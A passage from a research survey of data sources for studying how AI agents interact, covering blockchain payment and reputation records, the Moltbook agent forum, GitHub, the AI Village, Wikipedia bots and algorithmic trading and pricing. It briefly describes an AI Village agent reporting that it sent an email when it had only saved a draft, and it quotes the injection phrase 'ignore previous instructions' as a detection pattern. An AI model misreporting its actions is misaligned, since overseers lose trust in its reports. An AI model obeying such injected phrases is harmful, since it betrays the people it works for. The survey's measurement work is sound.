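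Later totals are higher but hard to compare with earlier ones. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities on 26 ledgers in August, but their figure for Base, 40,591, is lower than the one from May. They took their counts from a public website's data service, while Xiong and colleagues read events directly from the ledger, so the difference between the two totals does not measure growth.

Sybil accounts are accounts that one party runs while posing as many independent people. To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds back through earlier wallets and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. They ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs on the ledger), but exchanges often pay out from ordinary wallets, so the flagged group may include strangers who used the same exchange. The evidence for Sybil accounts is stronger in the largest groups,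 whose members went from agent to agent and posted the same scores with the same labels. The figure for BNB Smart Chain is also based on very few reviewers, about 45 out of 76.

### Why the scores are not evidence of good conduct

These scores are hard to use as a measure of which agents deal fairly, partly because they have no common scale. Reviewers choose their own labels and numbers. Some enter a rating out of 5, some a rating out of 100, and some an agent's revenue in dollars. Even among scores labeled "review" on Ethereum, the middle half ranged from 4 to 86.

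A single reviewer can also move an agent's average to any target. If an agent has *n* scores averaging *m*, one new score of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the average to *t*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9. One score of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero, and the registry accepts far larger numbers. Capping scores at 100 would help only a little, because the typical agent would still need only one extra top score to reach an average of 90. Posting a score costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum.

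Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new wallet. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made any transfers of the type that x402 uses. Sun and colleagues found no task numbers in 219 feedback files for early Ethereum agents. The standard's designers expected users to rely on reviewers they trust, but according to Xiong and colleagues, the services that would rate the reviewers don't exist yet.

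Even if all of this were fixed, the scores might not measure honesty. Common labels cover whether an agent was reachable or how quickly it responded, so an agent that is always online but lies to every customer could have a perfect reliability score.

The registries also contain few ratings of agents by other agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, examines 34,019 agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June 2026. About 95% had no recorded client, and ordinary accounts gave most of the ratings. This is weak evidence about how often agents deal with each other, because an ordinary account may belong to an agent and, as one reply to the post pointed out, much of the activity may happen off the ledger.

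### Job markets on the ledger

The Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), from the company Virtuals, comes closer to recording deals between agents. One agent hires another for a job, and the protocol holds the payment until the work is finished. An evaluator, which may be a third agent, can then approve or reject the work. If the evaluator approves, the provider gets the money minus fees. If the job fails or expires, the client gets a refund.

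An ACP job leaves more information on the ledger than an x402 payment. The entries show the client's, provider's and evaluator's addresses, the budget, the deadline, and whether the job ended in payment or a refund. Refunds are especially useful, because an agent that declines an x402 price leaves no record there.

However, approval doesn't prove that the work was good. Sun and colleagues show that if good and bad work can produce the same approved record, nobody can tell from the record whether the approval was a mistake. They also had 14 language models judge answers to 120 requests, and passed the verdicts to a contract built on ERC-8183, a draft standard for similar job markets. People had rated 72 of the answers below the threshold for approval, but the smallest Qwen model approved 57 of those. The contract followed the evaluator's decision every time. A careless provider with a lenient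 evaluator would therefore have the same record as a reliable provider.

There seems to be no scholarly study of ACP's jobs. The best public count is *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings* by RNWY, a small firm that indexes agent data and has no ties to Virtuals. By March 2026, RNWY had found 3,230,772 jobs and 28,724 participating addresses. Of those addresses, 27,441 had hired an agent and 2,091 had done work for others. One provider had taken more than 1.38 million jobs, over 40% of the total. RNWY suggests that this provider is a popular utility agent, which is plausible, but the firm doesn't report checking whether the provider and its clients had the same funder. Given what Ling and colleagues found in x402, that check is necessary before treating the jobs as independent hires.

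RNWY also counts jobs created, whether or not they were completed. Virtuals itself reported 1.77 million completed jobs and $470 million in "agent GDP" as of February 2026, according to Forkast's *The machine as buyer*. The article questions how many of those jobs were real commerce rather than internal tests. Dividing Virtuals' count by RNWY's would not give a reliable completion rate, because the dates differ and Virtuals may count jobs differently.

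Researchers can't easily fill the gaps by combining ACP with the registries. Xiong and colleagues found that clients' x402 payments for ACP jobs all go into one shared account without a job number. The providers' payout addresses didn't match any wallet that agents had declared under ERC-8004. A researcher who found a suspicious job would have no dependable way to look up the agent that performed it.

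### The five parts of the record

| Part | x402 payment | ERC-8004 entry | ACP job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | Two addresses | A number, the owner's address and a description that the owner wrote | Addresses of client, provider and evaluator |
| Instructions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Options | Absent | Absent | Absent, apart from the budget |
| Messages | Absent | Absent | Absent, apart from the stages of the job |
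| Outcome | Complete for the payment; nothing on delivery | Scores that almost anyone can post | Complete for payments and refunds; nothing reliable on the quality of the work |

Payments are the only thing public ledgers record better than companies do, because the data are complete, public and hard to alter. Their records of identity are much weaker. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that these systems don't necessarily tie an agent's identity to a verified person or firm. An address also doesn't show which model decided to pay, or whether a model was involved at all. A script that pays the same bill every minute leaves the same kind of entry as an agent that compared ten sellers.

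If Dana's agent had paid for the laptop through x402, the ledger would show even less than the payment processor's record, because it lists addresses instead of names. If the two agents had failed to agree, the ledger would show nothing. Researchers therefore can't use ledger data to calculate even one of the simplest measures of cooperation, the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

Ledgers could still help researchers check records from other sources. If an operator hands over a log that mentions a payment, anyone can confirm that the payment took place. An operator could also publish a digest of the log, a short code computed from its contents, on the day of the deal. The digest would reveal nothing useful about the negotiation, but a researcher who later received the log could use it to confirm that nobody had changed the log. Sun and colleagues propose a standard record that links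 each task to digests of the work and to the evaluator's decision. However, a file can match its digest and still have been wrong from the start. Of the 198 feedback files that Sun and colleagues matched to digests on the ledger, one named the wrong ledger for its payment.

Public ledgers may record less detail about agents' payments in future. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of agents' blockchain payments, describes systems in which agents exchange signed updates privately and later settle the total in one transfer. *A402* (2026) proposes a version for agents that combines many parties' payments and puts only the resulting balances on the ledger. This would make small payments faster, cheaper and more private, but it would also hide the individual transfers that Ling and colleagues used to tell independent customers from an operator's own wallets.

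## Public forums and shared workspaces where agents meet

Public forums for agents hold the largest readable record of agents addressing one another, because a site that lets any agent read its posts usually lets researchers read them too. Few of these posts lead to a payment or an agreement, whereas public ledgers show agents' payments without the messages behind them. Open forums are a poor place to bargain, since an agent with a price limit to protect has good reason to negotiate in private.

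### Moltbook

The largest such forum is Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, reply and vote. People set up the agents and can read everything, but the site's rules bar them from posting. Some have posed as agents to post anyway. Many of the agents run on free software called OpenClaw. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) explains that OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule and loads its character and memories from text files.

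*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, but De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only 184,909 had posted or commented by 6 October 2026. Weekly activity peaked at about 124,000 agents around the launch and then fell by more than 90%. In October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day.

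Meta now owns Moltbook. It agreed to buy the site on 10 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and Moltbook's team joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Within days, Moltbook revised its terms. Digital Today reports that the new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do, set a minimum age of 13 and disclaim the reliability of AI-generated content. De Marzo and colleagues were still collecting data through the public interface seven months after the sale, but outsiders' access depends on Meta, which could close the interface or start charging for it.

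That interface, or API, sends posts and comments to software on request. For *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) opened an account that never posted and used its key to download posts and comments from the site's first three and a half days. The API provides each message's text, author account, time and votes, and, for comments, the message being answered. It gives each agent's follower count but doesn't identify the followers.

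The agents' instructions are missing, and the public self-descriptions that many agents have are a poor substitute. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents' posts and comments matched their own descriptions. Only 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments passed a threshold that 5% of random pairings of posts and descriptions would pass. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents mostly ignore their declared interests, but the descriptions may never have reflected what the owners told the agents to do.

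The API also doesn't show which posts an agent read before it wrote. An agent that doesn't answer a request for help may have declined or may never have seen it, and researchers need to know which to measure cooperation.

### Seven copies of one site

Several groups have collected data from Moltbook, and their datasets differ far more than the dates they cover would suggest. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 12 days in a dataset called MolbookTraces. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 days. The data in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) runs to the end of July.

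| Collection | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 8.3 |
| MolbookTraces (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 28 January–8 February | 370,737 | 3,882,705 | 10.5 |
| Public dataset used by Lewis | First 12 days | 290,251 | About 1.8 million | 6 |
| MoltNet (Feng and colleagues) | 27 January–28 February | 1,044,201 | 3,156,286 | 3.0 |
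| Observatory Archive (Gautam and colleagues) | 27 January–14 April | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | 0.5 |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 January–31 July | 3,251,763 | 17,746,686 | 5.5 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January–6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 4.7 |

MolbookTraces has more comments from 12 days than MoltNet has from a month, and three times as many as the Archive has from 78 days. Yet Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that they captured only 51.7% of the posts on the site at the time. A researcher would get a much lower estimate of how often agents comment from the Archive alone than from MolbookTraces alone.

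Much of the difference comes from rate limits, which cap how much data a collector can request. By default, the Archive's collector requested the 50 newest posts every two minutes, which allows at most 36,000 posts a day. That was enough for March and April, when agents wrote about 20,400 posts on a typical day, but it was far below the 371,085 posts counted on 9 February.

Gautam and colleagues estimate that they sampled fewer than 10% of that day's posts, which is roughly 36,000 divided by 371,085. That estimate looks too low, because 371,085 comes from the Archive's own chart of daily volume, and MoltNet, which merges ten public collections, has about the same number for that day. If those posts were under a tenth of the total, agents would have written more than 3.7 million posts in one day, while De Marzo and colleagues found 4.2 million in over eight months. The collector may have caught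 up later or run faster than its default settings.

The gaps in the Archive's comments are more serious. Gautam and colleagues started collecting comments five days later than posts, under the same rate limits. Of the 728,759 posts that reported having comments, only 173,157 (23.8%) have even one comment in the Archive. This share probably overstates the coverage of comments, since a post with a hundred comments counts as covered if the Archive has one of them. According to MolbookTraces, agents had written at least 3,882,705 comments by 8 February, so the Archive's 1,213,007 can be at most 31% of those written during its 78 days.

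Losses like these distort measures of exchange even when they are random. Agent A has a link to agent B if A has ever replied to B, and reciprocity, *r*, is the share of links that go both ways. If a collector keeps each link with probability *q*, a link in the data looks mutual only if the collector also kept the one in the opposite direction, so measured reciprocity is *qr*. A collector that keeps 30% of links would turn a true reciprocity of 20% into 6%, making the agents look much less responsive than they are. Losses may also be uneven. A collector that visits each post once, soon after it appears, gets the first reactions but misses later answers.

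Even small projects run into the limits. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) planned to collect 10,000 posts for *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* but collected 3,050. De Marzo and colleagues have the largest collection, but their coverage of new posts fell to about 85% from June onward. The API returns at most 100 comments per request, so their software has to assemble long discussions from many requests, and some parts may be missing. Posts with 100 or more comments make up 0.49% of all posts but have about 62% of the comments.

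A larger collection isn't necessarily better, because much of it may be spam. De Marzo and colleagues found 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These posts carry about 10 million comments, roughly half of everything the researchers stored. The researchers excluded the flooded posts from their analysis, but the totals in the table include them.

The datasets also differ in how they were cleaned. About 597,000 of MoltNet's posts (57.2%) are machine-readable messages that claim units of a token, a practice known as minting. On 9 February, the share was 96%. To remove minting posts from a seven-week collection, *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) dropped five named minting submolts and any submolt with fewer than one comment per 20 posts, which removed 449,161 posts. This rule probably missed many minting posts, because MoltNet contains more of them from a shorter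 period, and Feng and colleagues found some in 47 submolts devoted to other subjects.

Combining collections can also create false patterns. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) joins posts from one source to comments from another, called moltnet, and describes the result as the complete public dataset for January to March. Its 3,161,324 comments are very close to the number in Feng and colleagues' dataset, which ends in February. If moltnet and Feng and colleagues' dataset are the same, posts from March would appear to have no replies, even if agents replied to them.

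The best choice for a new study is probably De Marzo and colleagues' collection with the flooded posts removed, since it is public and still growing. Di Ciocco and colleagues have also published their data, which could be used to check at least the first six months. The Archive remains useful for its posts, which its licence lets anyone reuse.

### How often the agents answer each other

In every collection, Moltbook's agents appear to broadcast more than they converse, but the size of the difference varies between collections. In Holtz's data, the median time to the first comment was 24 seconds among posts that received any, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. In the same data, 19.7% of links between agents were mutual, compared with 30–70% in some human social networks.

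Later collections report much lower reciprocity. Feng and colleagues give 2.9%. Gautam and colleagues state 5.85%, but their own counts, 1,774 mutual pairs among 127,238 links, give about 2.8%. Missing comments and differing definitions could each account for part of this sevenfold drop, so it does not show that agents became that much less responsive after the first week. Holtz's 70,145 links connect 63,246 pairs of agents, of which 6,899 are mutual. The mutual pairs contain 19.7% of the links but make up 10.9% of the pairs, so a study that counts pairs will report a lower number from the same data.

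The Archive's definition also excludes the most natural kind of answer, a post author's reply to a commenter. Gautam and colleagues draw a link from A to B when A comments on a post by B. If B then replies to A's comment, their method links B to itself, while Holtz's method counts the reply as an answer to A. Feng and colleagues similarly treat the 5.1% of comments that come from a post's own author as a sign of limited exchange, although some of these comments may be answers to other agents.

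The threads are shallow. Only 0.5% of the conversations in MoltNet reach replies to replies. De Marzo and colleagues looked at discussions with 25 to 99 comments, leaving out longer ones because they might be incomplete. They found that the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep, whatever the size of the discussion. Only 13.2% of these discussions had no nested replies, so agents do sometimes respond to one another.

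Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit as it was in the first half of 2008, just after Reddit had let users create their own communities. They counted the patterns of comments among every connected group of three participants. The only pattern more common on Moltbook was one participant commenting on two others who neither answered nor interacted with each other. Reddit had more chains and more mutual exchange. The comparison is weak evidence on whether agents are less sociable than people in general, since Reddit in 2008 had a small and unusual group of users, and an agent that runs twice a day may miss the reply.

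The share of posts that nobody answered also depends heavily on minting. It was 5.4% in Holtz's data and 65.6% in MoltNet. Minting posts claim a token and don't need a reply. If none of those in MoltNet received a comment, only about 20% of the other posts went unanswered. Feng and colleagues report that agents in MoltNet write an average of 7.0 posts and 137.8 comments. Dividing the totals by all 148,335 agents gives 7.0 posts but only 21.3 comments, so the comment average apparently covers only the agents that commented.

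Some of the exchanges are relevant to cooperation. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the minting in submolts devoted to other subjects, and classed 305 of them as complaints. Complaints also came from submolts that the minting had not reached. The researchers describe this as agents enforcing norms across communities. That may be too strong, because complaining took the agents almost no effort, and there were about 2,000 minting posts for every complaint. Evidence that the agents who received complaints changed their behaviour would be more convincing.

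The text can also reveal practices that nobody designed an experiment to find and that a count of replies would miss. Lewis describes agents that vet skills (add-on instructions that agents install) with a method adapted from Islamic hadith scholarship, which records who passed a saying to whom. Matching word patterns in the text is less helpful. Gautam and colleagues used patterns such as "ignore previous instructions" to flag 9,247 posts that may contain prompt injection. These patterns would also catch an agent that quotes such a phrase to warn others, so the number is only a rough guide to how often agents try to manipulate each other.

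Trade is a common subject on Moltbook, but negotiation seems rare. The Archive's word patterns flag 64.1% of posts as related to cryptocurrency, a category that includes minting, advertising and any mention of a wallet. The Archive has no label for offers, counteroffers or agreements. A researcher could search the text for them, but if two agents moved to private messages to settle a price, the forum would show only the start of the deal.

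### Code hosting

Agents interact for more practical purposes on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects. A contributor proposes a code change in a pull request, others comment and ask for corrections, and someone with the authority to decide accepts or rejects the change. Coding agents now open many pull requests, and other agents review some of them. In open-source projects, anyone can read the whole exchange.

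The main collection is AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). It began with 456,535 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A larger release, the dataset for a 2026 research challenge at the software-engineering conference MSR, has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. Detailed comments and reviews are available for only 33,596 pull requests, from projects that more than 100 users have bookmarked.

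These figures count changes that agents proposed, but people may have reviewed those changes, so the figures don't measure interaction between agents. To find exchanges between agents, a researcher also has to identify the reviewers. GitHub labels some accounts as bots, but an agent can also post through its owner's ordinary account.

Where both sides are agents, the record is richer than Moltbook's because it includes the proposed change, objections, revisions and the decision, and often automatic test results. Some projects also publish their standing instructions to coding agents in a file next to the code. Rejected proposals stay visible, so a researcher can calculate how often these exchanges end in agreement, which is impossible with ledger data.

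Pull requests are less useful for studying cooperation when the author and the reviewer work for the same project, as they often do. If both agents' principals want working software, a reviewing agent that accepts every correction gives up nothing. Pull requests to a stranger's project are more informative because the contributor may want a feature that the project's owners would then have to maintain.

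### The AI Village

The AI Village has fewer agents but much fuller logs. Sage, a non-profit, started it in April 2025 with four agents based on different models. Each agent had its own computer, and all four shared a group chat. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. Visitors to the project's website can replay the agents' messages and computer actions day by day.

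The main advantage over Moltbook is that readers can compare what an agent tells the others with what it did on its computer. For example, an agent may report that it sent an email when the replay shows that it only saved a draft. The agents' goals are also public, which makes it easier to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate or was following different instructions. In a later project, Sage asked each agent to run its own merchandise shop and compete for the highest profit, so an agent that helped the others could have hurt its own chances of winning.

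These logs fall between a staged market and deployment. The emails, websites and donations are real, but Sage chooses the models, goals and tools, and the agents don't act for separate principals with money at stake. With so few agents, one model's odd habits can shape a whole episode. The logs are better for studying how an agreement breaks down than for estimating how often that happens.

### Bots on Wikipedia

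Even a complete, public record can mislead, as researchers learned from Wikipedia long before language-model agents existed. Wikipedia's volunteers use bots, simple programs that fix links, correct formatting and remove vandalism. The site keeps every version of every page, so anyone can see when one bot reverts (undoes) another's edit.

Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, studied reverts between bots in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, while each human editor reverted other people about three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years. The researchers interpreted this as conflict the bots' designers had not intended.

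Geiger and Halfaker (2017) re-examined the question in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They sorted the reverts by the short explanations that bots attach to their edits and read many cases in context. The great majority were routine maintenance, and some of it was closer to collaboration than to conflict.

This can happen with redirects. Suppose page A redirects readers to page B. An editor renames B to C, so a bot updates A to point to C. A year later, another editor changes the name back to B, and a second bot points A to B again. This restores an earlier version of A, so software that detects reverts records the second bot as undoing the first bot's work. But both bots worked correctly, and any disagreement was between the two editors who chose different names.

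Agents' exchanges on GitHub and Moltbook can be misread in the same way. An agent that closes another agent's pull request may be rejecting its work or removing a duplicate, and an agent that never answers a comment may be unfriendly or may have stopped running. Geiger and Halfaker could correct the earlier reading because Wikipedia's bots explain their edits and the site requires operators to publicly describe each bot's purpose. Moltbook has no comparable record of its agents' purposes.

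## Automated trading and pricing data

Many of the programs that trade shares or set prices in online shops follow fixed rules, as Wikipedia's bots do. Trading and pricing programs have produced the oldest large records of automated parties responding to each other. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*). Trading in most major markets is now almost entirely electronic. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), considers professional trading without algorithms the exception, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

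Some of these programs apply a rule such as "stay a cent below the cheapest rival", and others use statistical models that their owners fitted to past prices. Most are not language models, so their records can't show how current language models cooperate. But researchers have studied them for years, and the results show how much an outsider can infer from orders and prices alone.

### How far language-model agents trade in 2026

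In May 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to special trading accounts. Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened one by late September. That is about 0.5% of the company's roughly 29 million users (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). Robinhood also reported that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Many of those uses may be requests for prices or portfolio data, so the figure doesn't show how often agents trade.

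Robinhood then announced agents inside its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, although the company's announcement described the feature as "coming soon". By default, the customer has to approve each trade. A trade that a person approves isn't agent-to-agent interaction in the sense used here, so a researcher would need to know each customer's approval setting.

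The crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have introduced similar features. Ang also reports that AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on another crypto exchange, Quidax, on 19 and 20 September. The research lab Transluce documented the attempts and found that they all failed. The exchange's price history alone would not show these attempts.

Professional firms seem to use AI agents less for trading. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) draws on regulators' survey of about 730 firms in the third quarter of 2025. The firms reported 836 uses of AI, nearly half of them still in development or testing. Only 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These counts cover all kinds of AI, so the number of language models that traded was probably lower.

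The survey is a poor guide to the largest trading firms. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the responses, while the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's biggest high-speed traders, supplied 8. More recent evidence points the same way but is thin. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that human traders expected to keep their work for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. The head of the crypto analytics firm Nansen told Ang that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. Both the traders and the Nansen head have an obvious interest in their own forecasts.

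There appears to be no public count of shops that let a language model set their prices. A shop's website shows the prices but not what set them.

### The layers of trading data

Trading data come in layers, and the more a layer reveals about who did what, the fewer people can see it.

| Layer | What it contains | What it leaves out | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and trades | The price, size and time of each trade | Who traded; orders that nobody accepted | Anyone, though detailed histories often cost money |
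| Order-book data | Every standing offer to buy or sell, every successful cancellation and every trade | Who placed each order; attempts that failed | Subscribers, including many universities |
| Exchange messages | Everything that traders and the exchange send each other, including failed attempts, with account codes | The programs' rules and the reasons for each order | The exchange, and regulators that request the messages |
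| Regulators' order records | Orders with codes for firms, customers or algorithms | The programs' rules; in the US, customers' names | Regulators, and the exchanges and firms that supply the data |

The largest set of regulatory records is the US Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders for US stocks and listed options across trading venues. It grew out of a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2012. According to an SEC order, its purpose is to give regulators timely access to comprehensive trading data.

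On 13 January 2026, the SEC approved an amendment that removed customers' names, addresses, birth years and Social Security numbers from the Audit Trail, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*. The amendment also ordered the deletion of personal data already in the system. Each customer still has an anonymous code, so an analyst can follow one customer's orders over time and across brokers. The change therefore has little effect on research on interaction, which depends more on linking orders from the same party than on knowing the party's name.

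Outsiders can't use the Audit Trail, even to check the SEC's arguments. SIFMA's *Government in the Dark* (2024) objects that the SEC used Audit Trail data the public could not review to justify major new rules. SIFMA represents brokers and banks that opposed some of those rules, but academics can't use the data either. They were once able to work with US futures data inside another regulator, until that arrangement ended.

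EU order records are more useful for studying programs because they can identify the algorithms involved. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 24 June 2016, trading venues must record which person or algorithm made the investment decision behind each order and which person or algorithm carried it out. National regulators can request these records. If a bank used a language model to decide what to buy and an older program to place the orders, the record could hold a different code for each.

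But firms assign these codes themselves, and a code doesn't show what kind of program it identifies. The fields also cover only algorithms inside the exchange's member firm, so if a customer's agent sends an order through a broker, the agent doesn't appear as an algorithm in either field. ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) left the rules unchanged because ESMA preferred to review its overlapping reporting systems together first.

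### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Aquilina and colleagues show how much the messages add to ordinary data. They studied races between trading programs, which happen when news makes an existing offer out of date. For example, if a share trades on two exchanges and its price jumps from £10.00 to £10.05 on one, anyone still offering to sell at £10.00 on the other is about to lose money. Fast programs race to buy at the old price, while the program that made the offer races to cancel it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. Economists call the winner's profit latency arbitrage.

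Order-book data record such a race as a single trade. The data omit the losers' failed orders to buy, and the seller's cancellation if it comes too late, because these attempts don't change the list of standing offers. An analyst therefore can't distinguish the race from an ordinary purchase by a pension fund.

The exchange does record the failures, because it has to tell each trader whose message came too late. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where two of the three researchers had worked, used its legal powers to request these messages from the London Stock Exchange. The data cover all the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest UK companies, over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They contain about 2.2 billion messages, with times accurate to a millionth of a second. The clock sat just outside the exchange's systems, so it recorded when each message arrived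 rather than when the exchange processed it.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when the messages met four conditions:

- At least two accounts acted on the same share at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- They were all trying to take an offer, or some were trying to take it and others to cancel it.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The attempts came at practically the same time.

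The last condition is the hardest to define, since no two messages arrive at exactly the same moment. In the main analysis, races made up about 22% of trading volume in the 100 largest companies. Allowing up to three milliseconds between messages raised the share to 44%. The share therefore depends on the definition, but even the lower figure is a large part of the market that was not visible in ordinary data.

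The 100 largest shares averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange caused it to be processed first.

A typical race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. Together, the races cost other investors about £4.20 for every £100,000 traded. The researchers estimate that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate the total at stake to be about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The global figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

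The account codes also identified the firms that were racing. Six firms had 82% of the race wins and 87% of the race losses. They took about 80% of the out-of-date offers that were taken in races but had posted only 42% of them. Much of the money therefore went from slower firms to these six. A researcher could not have found this without the codes.

Unlike most negotiation logs, exchange messages show the options that nobody took. A researcher can rebuild the order book at the time of each message and see every price that a program could have accepted. The messages also record all outcomes, but they don't include the programs' instructions, so a researcher cannot tell whether a firm that rarely took part in races chose not to or was too slow.

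Trading data also show less interaction between programs than they seem to. Two programs that race for the same offer are competing, but both are responding to the same news, and neither needs any information about the other. A researcher who wants to study how programs respond to each other has to find cases where one program's order triggers another's response.

Language models can't take part in races this fast because they need far longer than a few millionths of a second to produce an answer, but they can write the programs that do. If a language model writes a trading program that then trades by itself, the program's messages to the exchange will look much like any other program's, even though the model chose the strategy.

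### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Retail prices are easier to collect than exchange messages, but it is harder to tell which sellers use software to set them. Firms rarely disclose how they set prices or when they change the method (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*).

German petrol stations were a good place to study automated pricing because the law requires them to report every price change to the competition authority, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, so researchers can compare the same stations before and after.

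*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses structural breaks, dates when a station's pricing pattern changed abruptly, to infer which gas stations had adopted algorithmic pricing software. The measures included how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method, although a new manager or head-office policy could also cause a break at any one station.

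Knowing which stations adopted the software isn't enough to determine its effect. A station might adopt it because local competition is already changing, in which case its margin (the difference between what it charges and what the fuel costs it) could have changed even without the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since a national decision is less likely to depend on conditions in one town. A national decision could still coincide with other changes across the brand, such as a decision to aim for higher margins everywhere.

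Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In the 2020 working-paper version of their study, the increase was 9% in markets with more than one station. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did.

This pattern suggests that the increase comes from the way two automated stations affect each other. If the software only helped stations predict demand, a station with no rival should also have gained from it. If fuel had become more expensive for everyone, the increase should not depend on whether one or two stations had adopted the software.

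It is less clear why the programs have this effect. They may have learned that rivals will match any price cut, or the two stations may have bought software from the same vendor. Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss whether a vendor might act as a hub through which its customers coordinate. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know which software each station used, but the price data don't include that.

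### Repricing programs on Amazon

On Amazon, many sellers can offer the same product, and some use software to adjust their prices in response to rivals' prices. For *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), Chen, Mislove and Wilson collected the sellers and prices shown for 1,641 best-selling products over about four months. They didn't need Amazon's help because they used the same pages that shoppers see.

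To find sellers that used algorithms, the researchers looked for prices that changed often and closely followed a reference price, such as Amazon's own price or the lowest price from any other seller. More than 500 sellers met these criteria. The researchers published their data and the list of sellers, so others can test the method.

The rule finds pricing software only if it follows other sellers, so it would miss a program that sets prices from the seller's own stock levels. It might also flag an attentive person with a spreadsheet. The list can't show how many pricing programs respond to rivals, because it includes sellers only if they respond.

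Amazon's own software was a third automated party. For each product, it chooses which seller to feature in the "buy box", the part of the page with the button for adding the item to the cart. Researchers at Northeastern University reported that the box was much more likely to feature sellers with algorithmic pricing, even though some of them charged more. Two sellers' programs that seem to be responding to each other may both be trying to win the box. The pages show which seller won but not how Amazon's software decided, so only Amazon could tell whether the programs were responding to each other or competing for the box.

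Prices on a page also record offers rather than sales. A seller may leave a high price on an out-of-stock product, and a researcher who counts that price will overstate what people paid.

### What high prices can and can't show

Studies often examine whether pricing programs coordinate, meaning that they keep prices high by avoiding competition. High prices that move together are consistent with coordination, but at least three other causes would produce the same pattern.

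Two sellers' prices can be correlated because the sellers share a cost, even if neither has ever looked at the other's price. Suppose each price is the same wholesale cost *c* plus a margin *m* that varies independently of the cost and of the other seller's margin. If both margins have the same variance, the correlation between the prices is Var(*c*)/(Var(*c*) + Var(*m*)), where Var is variance. When the cost's variance is four times the margins' variance, the correlation is 0.8.

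Researchers can account for sellers' costs when they can observe them. Assad and colleagues could study margins because wholesale fuel prices are available. Chen and colleagues couldn't see what Amazon sellers had paid for their stock, but wholesale costs seldom change several times a day, so they are unlikely to explain why some sellers' prices changed so often.

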